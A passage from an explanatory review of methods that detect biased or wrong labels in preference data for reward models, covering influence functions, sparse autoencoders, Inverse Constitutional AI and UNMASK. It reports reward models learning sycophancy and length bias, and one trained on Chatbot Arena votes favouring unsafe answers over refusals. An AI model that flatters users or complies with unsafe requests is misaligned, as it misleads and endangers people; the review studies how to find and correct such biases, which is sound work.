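The source of the trusted pairs matters more. Min and colleagues replaced the *Concise* set with 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, which is also human-labelled, again choosing pairs where the more helpful response was shorter. HelpSteer2 has more varied prompts, and its responses come from a newer model. The AUC dropped from 0.800 to 0.620, roughly the same as using the reward model's confidence, which needs no trusted set. A developer should therefore draw trusted pairs from the same prompts and models as the training data, even if a cleaner set exists elsewhere.

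Building a trusted set of this kind also requires someone to identify the bias first. Filtering pairs by length makes sense only if someone already suspects a length bias, and the *Concise* set was not designed to reveal other biases, such as a preference for confident language. Alternatively, experts could label a random sample without selecting for any feature. Influence scores would then, in principle, flag any label that conflicts with the experts' standard, but they would not distinguish one bias from another or from ordinary mistakes, and a rare bias might not appear in 50 pairs.

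### Correcting the flagged labels

Min and colleagues also flipped the labels with the highest influence scores and retrained the reward model. When they flipped 9.84% of the labels, one and a half times the number they had corrupted, accuracy on the *Concise* set rose from 49.9% to 64.1%. The reward model trained on the original labels reached 58.5%. They suggest that flipping also corrected biased labels that were already in HH-RLHF before they corrupted it.

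Accuracy on the pairs where people preferred the longer response fell at the same time, from 44.9% to 38.1%. The researchers describe this as a modest trade-off, but the two results look less favourable together. The table shows how often each reward model scored the shorter response higher.

| Training labels | Prefers shorter, when people chose shorter | Prefers shorter, when people chose longer | Accuracy on all pairs |
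|---|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 55.1% | 47% |
| Same, after flipping 9.84% | 64.1% | 61.9% | 49% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 58.2% | 49% |

A reward model that had learnt what people prefer would score the shorter response higher much more often in the first column than in the second. None of the three does, and all are slightly less accurate than a coin toss. Flipping the flagged labels made the reward model score the shorter response higher almost regardless of which response people had chosen. The reward model in the sycophancy study correctly predicted about 72% of labels from the same family of data, so either the reported accuracies contain an error or the reward models in the length experiment had barely learnt the task. Someone needs to find out which before developers rely on the length results.

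The sycophancy experiment doesn't have this problem. Accuracy across both groups of validation pairs rose from 64% to 70% after the researchers flipped 6.26% of the labels. However, there were only 321 pairs, and 171 of them were the trusted set the researchers had used to choose which labels to flip. A fair test would use pairs that weren't used to make that choice.

### Labels that nobody had altered

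The best evidence that influence functions can find real mistakes comes from the unaltered dataset. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels most suspect for length bias to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33. The four reviewers, two of whom wrote the paper, did not see the original labels or know which response came first.

One flagged label concerned a user who was locked out of their car and wanted to know whom to call. The annotator rejected a short reply that suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance number and chose a longer one about an app for getting a jump-start. The label is almost certainly wrong, but the reason is unclear. The annotator may have preferred the longer reply for its length, or may have liked its specific instructions and not noticed that they solved a different problem.

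A better comparison group would help separate these explanations. The random hundred included labels where the shorter response won, while the detector was designed to find suspect labels where the longer one won. If HH-RLHF labels are wrong more often when the longer response wins, part of the difference between 47 and 13 would appear in any sample of such labels. Comparing the flagged labels with random pairs in which the longer response won by a similar margin would show how much the influence score contributes.

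Random labelling errors can also make a reward model rely more on response length. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that the correlation between reward and length was 0.16 for a reward model trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, and 0.39 when half the labels were swapped at random, which left them with no information about preference. A developer who finds that a reward model favours long responses therefore can't conclude that annotators do, and removing wrong labels could reduce the model's bias even if the errors were unrelated to length.

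### Correcting an annotator's habits

Influence scores can also guide an annotator towards an expert's standard. Min and colleagues simulated this with an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob. Alice slightly penalised verbosity, with a weight of −0.33. All five versions of Bob rewarded it, with weights from 1.1 to 5.1. Bob labelled 8,218 pairs from HelpSteer2 and agreed with Alice on about 73% of them.

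The researchers used Alice's labels on 432 other pairs as the trusted set and split Bob's labels at the median influence score. They treated the more harmful half as probably wrong, then fitted a linear classifier to find the weights on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity that best separated the halves. Adopting those weights raised Bob's agreement with Alice by 15.8%. Using 50 of Alice's labels worked almost as well as using 400. The two distance-based detectors made Bob's labels worse.

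This is easier than correcting a real person, because real annotators may also disagree about whether a response is correct. People are also unlikely to change their habits by studying thousands of influence scores, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Tests by other researchers

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of the planted-bias test. The closest comparison is by Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*. They trained a small reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and used 100 randomly chosen pairs as the trusted set, so they were looking for harmful labels in general rather than a named bias. Removing the worst 10% of labels and retraining increased accuracy by at most 1.5%, which was not statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs.

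They also tested a simpler score that leaves out the inverse Hessian and compares gradients directly. It was better at finding the most helpful labels but did no better than random removal at finding harmful ones. If this result holds for other datasets, developers who want to detect bias can't skip the inverse Hessian, the part of the calculation that takes the most compute.

Influence functions can work much better when the right label is obvious from the data. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, relabelled 20% of handwritten nines as fours and scored each training image by its effect on test images that the model got wrong. At one threshold, they caught almost 90% of the false labels while flagging only 0.4% of the others, which implies a precision of about 96%. On chest X-rays, false labels also tended to have higher scores, but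 the scores separated them from the other labels much less clearly. Preference labels are harder still, because two careful people can disagree about which response is better. Jørgensen and colleagues also note earlier findings that approximations of the inverse Hessian can become inaccurate in larger networks.

Influence scores can also fit a trusted set too closely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, divided 5,000 preference pairs into thirds by influence and continued training a language model on each third. The pairs scored as most harmful made the model worse on separate test pairs, which supports using influence to find bad labels. But the pairs scored as most helpful eventually increased the loss on the test pairs too, and only the middle third gave steady improvement. The researchers also found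 that a pair can help one model and harm another, so a developer who changes the model may get a different list of suspect labels.

Calculating exact gradients for those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on one high-end GPU, even though the model had only a billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues proposed instead tuning a second model on the trusted set and comparing the two models' losses on each pair. This took five minutes, and its selections overlapped with those of the exact method by 70 to 78%. To save computation, *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small text encoder to imitate influence rankings.

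Other methods use trusted pairs without calculating influence. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses them to tune a training method that gives less weight to doubtful labels. In simulations with artificial comparisons described by numerical features, 83 to 94% of its flags were right, and precision was highest when the flips were clearest. In the same simulations, two competing methods caught nearly every flip, but only 18 to 37% of their flags were right. Detection is harder on real text. One of the competing methods, *PLC-DPO* (2026), estimates during training how likely each label is to be wrong. It reached an AUC of 0.731 on real text when 20% of labels had been flipped at random.

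Researchers have since extended influence scores to reinforcement learning, the later stage of tuning in which a language model learns from rewards for its own responses. *RL-IF* (2026) includes a test on reducing toxic responses, and *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses the scores to find responses with unfaithful reasoning. Like the work on preference labels, the second paper reports that errors in the trusted set make the scores less accurate.

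## Sparse autoencoders: finding preferences that nobody named in advance

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns, from the responses themselves, a short list of ways in which one response in a pair tends to differ from the other. A researcher can then test which of these differences predict the labels. This method doesn't need a trusted set, and because nobody has to choose the features in advance, it can find differences that nobody had thought to look for.

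Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) ran the main test of this approach in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, applying it to seven preference datasets. Their method, WIMHF, needs the responses, the labels and two kinds of off-the-shelf language model, one to represent the responses as numbers and one to describe what the autoencoder has learnt.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. People can't interpret embeddings directly, because each number reflects many properties of the text.

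An autoencoder converts such a list into a set of features and tries to rebuild the list from those features alone. In a sparse autoencoder, only a few features can be nonzero for any one input. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, explains that this limit makes sense because a dataset may span many concepts, but a single text usually contains only a few.

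For an input d, the calculation is:

z = the largest values of (W·d + b), with the rest set to zero

rebuilt d = V·z + c

loss = sum of squared differences between d and rebuilt d

Here z holds the features, and training adjusts W, b, V and c to minimize the loss. Each feature has its own column in V, a fixed pattern of numbers. The rebuilt list is the sum of these patterns, each multiplied by its feature's value. The network can use only a few patterns at a time, so it does best with patterns that recur across the dataset. Many of these match a concept that a person can name.

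### One pair through the three steps

One of the seven datasets is Community Alignment, in which annotators chose among four responses that a single language model had written to express diverse values. In one conversation, a beginner asked for help building a website. Response A suggested starting with the site's purpose, content and audience. Response B suggested first considering the site's environmental impact and choosing a host that uses renewable energy. The annotator preferred A.

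To measure how the responses differ, WIMHF first uses an OpenAI model to turn each one into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, then subtracts B's embedding from A's. The autoencoder, trained on such differences from the whole dataset, converts the result into 32 features, of which four are nonzero on average. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive values, but Movva and colleagues also allow negative ones, so the sign shows which response has more of a feature. They print the website pair but not its feature values, so the values in this table are invented.

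| Feature | Value | Response with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasises sustainability | −2.0 | B |
| Gives concrete suggestions without reframing the question | +1.5 | A |
| Emphasises gradual preparation | +0.8 | A |
| Focuses on education and learning | +0.4 | A |
| The other 28 features | 0 | Neither |

The features start as numbered columns, so the next step is to name them. For each feature, the program samples five pairs from the top 5% of its values and prompts GPT-5 to describe what distinguishes the two responses. It repeats this with different samples to get five candidate descriptions. A smaller model then labels 300 held-out pairs for each description, giving +1 if response A fits it better, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. For the website pair and the description "emphasises sustainability", the label should be −1, which agrees with the feature's negative value.

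A description's fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the feature's values. The program keeps the best of the five descriptions and drops the feature if the correlation could be due to chance. This test is lenient, since with 300 pairs and 32 features a correlation of about 0.18 passes. The average fidelity was 0.33, so a typical description accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in its feature. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the judge can give only three answers while the feature varies continuously. Movva and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values before drawing conclusions.

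In the last step, a logistic regression for each feature predicts the annotator's choice, as in the sycophancy study, but with only two inputs, the feature's value and the difference in word count. To make the feature's coefficient easier to read, the researchers convert it to the difference in response A's win rate between pairs where A has more of the feature and pairs where B does, holding length constant. For sustainability the difference is −34 percentage points. Since the order of the responses is random, the two win rates should be equally far from 50%, so a response emphasising sustainability wins about 33% of the time and its rival about 67%. The 6-point effects in the sycophancy study were departures from an even split, so the comparable figure here is 17 points.

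Testing features one at a time brings back the problem of correlated features. Response B both mentions sustainability and turns a practical question into an ethical one. In Community Alignment, concrete suggestions without this kind of reframing raise the win rate by 36 points. Adding the two effects predicts that A wins 81% of the time, which is too high if they overlap. When the researchers put the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into joint regressions, 47 of the 50 still predicted the labels. This suggests that most of the effects aren't duplicates of one another, although the paper doesn't report how much they shrank in the joint regressions.

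### What a dataset can measure

The autoencoder and the descriptions don't use the annotators' labels. They show the ways a dataset's responses differ, which Movva and colleagues call its measurable preferences. The regression then finds the expressed preferences, the differences that predict what annotators chose.

If both responses in every pair express secular values, or both express traditional ones, the labels contain no information about which values annotators favour. A detector's estimate of zero bias is therefore meaningful only if the responses differed in the feature being measured often enough for annotators to choose based on it.

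PRISM and Community Alignment show how much this depends on the way developers produce the responses. Both projects gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. On abortion, for example, one model gives information and another declines to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model instructed to vary the values it expressed, so they differ in content, such as luxury versus budget travel, or optimism versus criticism. PRISM's labels can therefore show whether annotators dislike evasive answers, while Community Alignment's are better suited to showing which values they favour. A developer can find out which preferences the labels could reveal before paying for any.

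### Testing the features

If the features capture what annotators care about, they should predict the labels. The next table gives the AUC for separating chosen from rejected responses, as in Oprea and Bâra's experiment, using the 32 features, the full embeddings, and a reward model trained from Llama-3.2-3B. The final column shows the share of the reward model's improvement over chance that the features achieve. In the Reddit data, the responses are users' comments, and the one with far more upvotes counts as preferred.

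| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share of reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

Results vary widely around the average. On Chatbot Arena the features predict votes almost as well as a reward model, but on HH-RLHF they miss most of what can be predicted. The full embeddings already lack about half of the reward model's gain on HH-RLHF, so the autoencoder accounts for less than a third of the shortfall. The sycophancy study showed that a short list of features can nearly match a reward model on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, at least when a language model scores them after reading the conversation.

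All these figures exclude prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. Movva and colleagues removed these prompts because their labels may depend mainly on correctness, which embeddings are unlikely to encode.

The researchers also compared the features with explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their preferences. WIMHF never used these explanations. In 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four most active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. (The October 2025 preprint has the same main results as the conference version, except that one figure caption gives 59.9% and 33.7%.) A third of explanations match random features, so some of the feature descriptions must be general enough to fit almost anything. GPT-5 also had instructions to ignore direction,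 so if an annotator praised a discussion of AI, the feature "does not discuss AI" counted as a match. The result is good evidence that the features concern things annotators notice, but it doesn't test whether the regression correctly identified which side they favoured.

Three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated the 47 features that remained predictive in the joint regressions. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The raters saw only the strongest features and had no comparison set, and Movva and colleagues call the exercise a "sniff test".

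Comparing the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data with a few directions, gives a stronger result. On average, only 4.9 of the 32 directions from principal component analysis had a description that passed the fidelity test, compared with 19.6 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder also produced more predictive features than Inverse Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model proposes the principles itself.

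It is less clear whether a second run would find the same features. The researchers trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF from different random starting points, matched each feature to its closest counterpart, and printed five matched pairs that look similar. They don't report what share of all features matched well. In a similar comparison with a different embedding model, one printed pair matches two different concepts, withholding instructions for harmful acts and giving brief, unspecific answers. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns more generally that a sparse autoencoder can work well even if its features aren't reproducible. A developer would be wise to run the method several times and trust the patterns that recur.

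### Refusals on Chatbot Arena

The most striking result comes from votes on Chatbot Arena, which was called LMArena when the paper came out. In that data, 22 of the 32 features had a usable description, and seven predicted which response won. These five had the largest effects.

| Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs where it is nonzero |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |
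| Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 points | 22% |
| Headings, lists and bold type | +19 points | 45% |
| Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 points | 9% |
| Generic one-sentence refusal | −8 points | 4% |

A response that refuses therefore wins only about 35% of the time against an equally long one that doesn't. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where this feature was strongest. Typically, one model had declined to write something sexual or violent, the other had written it, and the voter chose the one that complied. The labels may accurately record what visitors wanted, but they are strongly biased if they are meant to identify the response a safe assistant should give.

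The 31 points reflect more than refusals, however. A language model that the researchers used to detect explicit refusals found one in 8.8% of pairs, but the feature is nonzero in 16%. At least 45% of the pairs behind the estimate therefore contain no explicit refusal, so the feature must also respond to something milder. Another feature, described as producing explicit or erotic content instead of refusing, changed the win rate by only 1 point, although the descriptions alone would suggest a large positive effect.

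Unlike LMSYS's style control, the regression also doesn't account for which model wrote each response. This may explain why formatting looks so much more important in WIMHF's results. If better models use more headings and lists, WIMHF attributes part of their advantage to formatting. The two analyses also measure formatting in different units and use votes from different periods, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, adding the model's identity to the regression would be an easy improvement for any dataset that records it.

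Among crowdworkers in HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. To compare datasets on the same features, Movva and colleagues picked a general set and had a language model judge 10,000 pairs per dataset for each feature. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stresses harms raised it on Reddit but lowered it in Community Alignment. Developers often combine several datasets to train one reward model, so opposite preferences can cancel out or affect the model in unintended ways.

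### Flipping a thousand labels

The features can also pick out individual labels. Movva and colleagues took the Chatbot Arena pairs with the strongest values on the refusal feature and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They then trained a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the model must score the right response highest out of several.

Trained on the original votes, the reward model answered 8.9% of the safety questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. It had learnt to favour unsafe responses. After the researchers flipped 1,000 labels, accuracy rose to 46.2%. The paper's abstract reports this gain as "+37%", meaning percentage points. Changes in accuracy in other areas, including maths and instruction following, were within the margin of error.

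This shows that a few labels can have a large effect on a reward model, and that the feature helped find labels that mattered. It doesn't show how precise the feature is, because nobody reread the 1,000 pairs to count the wrong labels, as reviewers did for the influence functions. The researchers also don't compare flipping the labels with deleting the same pairs. Flipping replaces preferences against refusals with preferences for them, so it could make a reward model score refusals too highly, and the researchers give no separate result for harmless requests.

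The autoencoder may also not have been the best tool for choosing these labels. Peng and colleagues, who include Movva, argue that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering unknown concepts but often do worse than simple methods once someone has named the concept. They cite a study with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than classifiers that used the language model's own activations. They advise having a language model label the data directly for any concept the autoencoder finds. By that reasoning, a developer who knows that voters punish refusals should ask a language model to find unsafe requests where the refusal lost, and flip those labels.

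The same 1,000 flips also changed the leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A gain of that size raises a 50% chance of beating an opponent to 66%. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points.

### Why the sustainability penalty may not be a bias

In Community Alignment, the 34-point penalty on sustainability is even larger than the penalty on refusals in Chatbot Arena. Hostility to environmental concerns is unlikely to be the main explanation, because 75% of the annotators describe their politics as centrist or left-leaning.

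Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. A user who wanted stylish outfits for a formal event got a response about renting or buying second-hand, and the beginner who wanted a website got advice on renewable energy. Since the developers had asked the language model for responses with diverse values, it probably brought up the environment where few people would have. An annotator who rejects such a response reasonably expects it to answer the question, so the label isn't biased.

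This explanation is plausible, but the researchers support it with only three printed examples, and one fits less well. In that one, a user asked what was driving the growth of remote work, and the rejected response said that people wanted to reduce emissions from commuting. That may be a weak answer, but it is on topic. A better test would estimate the effect separately for prompts where the environment is relevant. Suppose such prompts make up 5% of the pairs, and the sustainability response wins 60% of those pairs but only 32% of the rest. Its overall win rate would be about 33%, matching the observed figure, even though annotators favoured it on the prompts where it was relevant.

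A reward model trained on the labels could still become biased. If nearly every response about sustainability loses, the reward model may learn to score such responses low even when a user asks how to cut the emissions from heating their home. Movva and colleagues see a similar risk in HH-RLHF, where expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowers the win rate by 14 points. Annotators may have been right to prefer a direct answer in most of those pairs, but a reward model could learn to penalise all uncertainty.

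Flipping the labels would be a mistake here because it would teach the reward model to favor responses that lecture about energy when a beginner asks about websites. A developer should instead collect more pairs in which sustainability is relevant. Someone therefore has to read enough of the pairs before correcting a discovered pattern to know whether the problem is in the annotators' choices or in the responses they had to choose from.

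Reading the pairs may not settle the matter either, because WIMHF, like the earlier regressions, finds only correlations. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that two options can differ in thousands of ways at once. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't influence annotators. A developer who wants to predict what a reward model will learn can therefore use the correlations as they are. Showing that annotators are biased would still require new labels on counterfactual pairs.

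### What 32 features leave out

The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct embeddings accurately across the whole dataset. Capturing a difference that is common, or that changes the embedding a lot, reduces the error more than capturing one that is rare and subtle, so the rare and subtle difference is less likely to get one of the 32 features. Some rare differences still get one. In PRISM, a feature for missing information about Israel and Palestine is nonzero in only 2% of pairs, but a change of topic affects an embedding much more than a slightly more flattering tone would.

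The choice of 32 features is a compromise. On Community Alignment, 32 features yielded 24 distinct, well-described concepts, while 128 yielded 72. The researchers kept the smaller number because a larger share of the extra features were redundant and adding them did not improve the AUC. This is a sensible default for a readable summary, but a rare bias can be missing from the list without noticeably lowering the AUC. A developer looking for unknown biases would do better to accept the redundancy and read the longer list.

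Even a longer list would cover only part of how responses differ. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model propose 15 named dimensions for comparing chatbot responses, which captured 6% of the variation between the responses' embeddings. Their dimensions for moral dilemmas, films and wines captured 14 to 17%. Much of the remaining variation probably has nothing to do with what people prefer, but we can't tell from the embeddings alone.

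### Leaving out the prompt

The autoencoder takes only the two responses as input. Movva and colleagues tried adding the prompt and found little benefit. Across their datasets, the average AUC for predicting labels was 0.717 with embeddings of the responses alone and 0.722 with the prompt included. When they also let the effect of a response depend on the prompt, the AUC reached 0.726. They suggest that the prompt adds little because a response often implies what the user asked. An answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1,000" makes the request fairly clear.

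The prompt matters for detecting bias, even though the average gain is small. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't predict which one wins, but it affects which differences between them matter. Refusing is right for only some requests, and mentioning sustainability is helpful only if the user would care. On HH-RLHF, allowing for such interactions between the prompt and the responses raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, a larger gain than the average.

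Sycophancy may be the most serious omission. None of the 24 features that WIMHF described in HH-RLHF concerns agreement with the user's views, which was among the strongest predictors in the sycophancy study. The closest is "expresses affirmation/well-wishing", which had no effect on the win rate. The two studies used different parts of the dataset, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But a detector without access to the user's message may be unable to distinguish a response that agrees with a mistake from one that agrees with a correct claim.

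Movva and colleagues suggest, as future work, training an autoencoder that takes the prompt into account. Features can also be taken from inside a language model instead of from embeddings, as in *SparseRM* (2025), which uses them to predict preferences. For a test of truthfulness, the features it selected included one for untrue remarks and another for negation or disagreement, both of which would help detect sycophancy. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder inside a reward model to find the features that make its preferences unstable.

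## Rules proposed by a program and then tested on the labels

A program can have a language model write candidate rules directly, such as "select the more polite output", instead of learning numbered features and describing them afterwards. The program then counts how often each rule picks the response that annotators picked. Inverse Constitutional AI writes its rules as sentences, which a language model has to interpret, while UNMASK writes them as short pieces of code.

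### From sample pairs to principles

Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic published in 2022, starts with a written list of principles (a constitution) and has a language model judge responses by it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with the labels instead and looks for the principles that best reproduce them. Its method, ICAI, has five steps.

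1. A language model reads one preference pair with its label and proposes several principles that could explain the choice.
2. The program groups similar principles by their embeddings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and answers "first", "second" or "not relevant".
5. The program compares these answers with the labels. It drops principles that don't help, along with those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones and keeps the top few, usually five.

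To test the result, the researchers give the finished list to a language model and measure how many of the original labels it reproduces.

### Tests on invented, real and flipped labels

The first three datasets in the table are synthetic, with 30 pairs each and three known rules behind the labels. AlpacaEval contains human labels, and the researchers used 65 pairs to find the principles and another 65 to test them.

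| Labels | Model | Agreement without principles | Agreement with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer cats, green and lemon ice cream | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| Prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 92% |
| The same, flipped | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |

ICAI can recover strong, simple rules, although the synthetic tests used the same pairs to find the principles and to check them. On AlpacaEval's real labels, the principles lowered agreement slightly because GPT-4o already shares most of the annotators' preferences. High agreement on those labels therefore can't show that the annotators followed the listed principles.

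Reversing GPT-4o's own choices would have matched 72% of the flipped labels, more than the 66% that the principles matched. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can make a model adopt an "opposite persona" and reverse its judgement even where no principle applies. If so, the 66% is weak evidence about the individual principles. A dataset with every label flipped also differs greatly from one with a slight bias.

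The proposals needed testing. When the researchers replaced the last two steps with a random choice of principles, agreement fell from 66% to 41% on flipped AlpacaEval and from 87% to 52% on the cats, green and lemon data. A language model's guesses about why annotators chose a response are therefore poor evidence until someone checks them against the labels.

The researchers also tried ICAI on two regional groups in PRISM. One group had favoured the model Mistral 7B, and principles drawn from 30 of the group's pairs mostly asked for concise answers. These principles raised agreement with the group's labels from 58% to 77%, while principles drawn from the other group lowered it to 50%. Because there were so few pairs, the researchers again tested the principles on the data used to find them, so the principles are only possible explanations of the group's taste.

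### Biases in three public datasets

To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena. They hand-picked those that looked like unwanted biases and used GPT-4o-mini to apply them to about 13,000 pairs. The first figure in each cell is the share of relevant pairs in which the principle matched the label. The figure in brackets is the share of all pairs to which the principle was relevant.

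| "Select the response that..." | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| is more concise and structured | 47% (99%) | 43% (96%) | 43% (95%) |
| contains redundant information | 45% (7%) | 40% (13%) | 35% (3%) |
| provides a numbered list format | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 59% (11%) | 57% (11%) | 49% (31%) |
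| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

A figure below 50% means that annotators usually chose the other response. The first two rows are almost exact mirror images, so they seem to measure the same thing. It is unlikely that 97% of Arena pairs contain an overlong answer, so GPT-4o-mini probably applied "overly lengthy" to whichever response was longer. When it labeled a response redundant, Arena voters chose the other one 60% of the time. Much of the apparent preference for longer responses may therefore be due to their content.

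Findeis and colleagues also say a preference for assertive answers is notably common in political contexts, but their figures don't support this. On Chatbot Arena, "lacks nuance in political analysis" matched 49% of the relevant labels, and "promotes divisive political statements" matched 52% of about 90. On PRISM, both matched well below 50%.

All these figures are raw win rates, which, unlike WIMHF's, don't hold length constant.

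### Different models apply the same rule differently

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Findeis, reports an experiment in which six language models applied the same principles. When two different models both rated a principle as relevant, they chose the same response 73% of the time, compared with 81% within a single model.

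Disagreement of this size can hide part of a bias. If each model misapplies a principle at random on 16% of pairs, two models will agree on about 73%. A principle that matches 60% of the labels will then appear to match only 57%. The errors may also be biased towards the response the model prefers, as GPT-4's scores might be in the sycophancy study.

A list of principles also doesn't specify what to do when the principles conflict. Clifford and colleagues judged each pair in two ways, by giving a language model the whole list and by taking a majority vote of the individual principles. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. The researchers then discarded weak principles early and rewrote unclear ones using examples where those principles had failed. This raised agreement to 78%, but the language model's accuracy in reproducing the labels rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%. For detecting bias,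 it is safer to report each principle's match rate, from more than one model, than to rely on the whole list's performance.

### The refusals that ICAI missed

Movva and colleagues compared ICAI with their own method, WIMHF. They report that WIMHF found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. It also found the Chatbot Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers over refusals, which ICAI missed. An independent comparison would be valuable because Movva and colleagues were evaluating their own method.

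ICAI's ranking may explain this. The table compares two rules on 1,000 pairs. The first is a length rule that uses the Arena figures, and the second is an invented rule against refusals that applies to 9% of pairs and is right in 80% of those.

| Rule | Relevant pairs | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the longer response | 970 | 554 | 416 | 138 |
| Prefer the response that doesn't refuse | 90 | 72 | 18 | 54 |

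The refusal rule is far more accurate but scores lower because it applies less often. With ICAI's default settings, it wouldn't be ranked because it falls below the 10% minimum. Explicit refusals appear in 8.8% of the Arena pairs that Movva and colleagues studied, so a real refusal rule could easily fall below that minimum too.

Lowering the minimum might therefore fix the problem. Movva and colleagues cite Zeng and colleagues (2025), who also prompted language models and grouped their answers, and did find that many Arena votes conflict with safety. The failure may come from ICAI's filter rather than from asking a language model for rules.

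### UNMASK: rules written as code

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) is a system for finding shortcuts, which are surface patterns that predict a label without being part of the task. It is designed for text classifiers and was tested mainly on MNLI, a dataset where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns. For each pattern, it writes a description and a line of Python that returns true or false, for instance by checking whether a text has more than 300 words. A second model, Qwen3-32B, compares the code with the description, and GPT-4o rewrites any code that doesn't match. The program then merges near-duplicates, which reduced 625 proposals to 172 rules on MNLI.

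Next, the program runs every rule on the data and tests whether it predicts a label. It uses 70% of the examples for a first test and the other 30% to confirm the result. The program keeps a rule only if it has a statistically significant association with the label in both parts (with a correction for testing many rules at once) and an odds ratio of at least 1.5.

### What an odds ratio measures

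The odds of being chosen are the number of chosen responses divided by the number of rejected ones. An odds ratio compares these odds for responses with and without a feature. Suppose 400 responses divide as follows.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a list | 60 | 40 | 1.50 |
| Without a list | 140 | 160 | 0.875 |

The odds ratio is 1.50 / 0.875, or about 1.7. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means the feature goes with rejection. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate the ratio for whichever label the feature goes with, so their reported values are all above 1.

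In a logistic regression, the odds ratio for a yes-or-no feature is exp(coefficient). The strongest effects in the sycophancy study had coefficients of about 0.25, or odds ratios of about 1.28. UNMASK would usually discard a bias of that size, even if the evidence for it were clear.

### The causal check

A large odds ratio doesn't show that a model trained on the data uses the feature, so UNMASK tests this by having GPT-4o edit examples to remove the feature without changing the correct answer. The program confirms the removal by running the rule again, and Qwen3-32B works out the correct answer without seeing the original label. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits had preserved the correct answer. UNMASK counts a feature as exploited by the model if the edits lower the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop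 is statistically significant.

Nine of the top ten features on MNLI passed this test for the language model BERT, and six passed for RoBERTa, a later model trained on the same data. RoBERTa's predictions shifted by less than 3 points for three features that BERT used, which is good evidence that models can learn different shortcuts from the same labels.

The feature with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, failed the test for both models. It flags pairs with a word such as "always" in the first sentence and one such as "never" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee that a model uses the feature. But the test had only 27 edited examples, which was probably too few to tell, and the average shift of about 7 points was similar to that of some features that passed.

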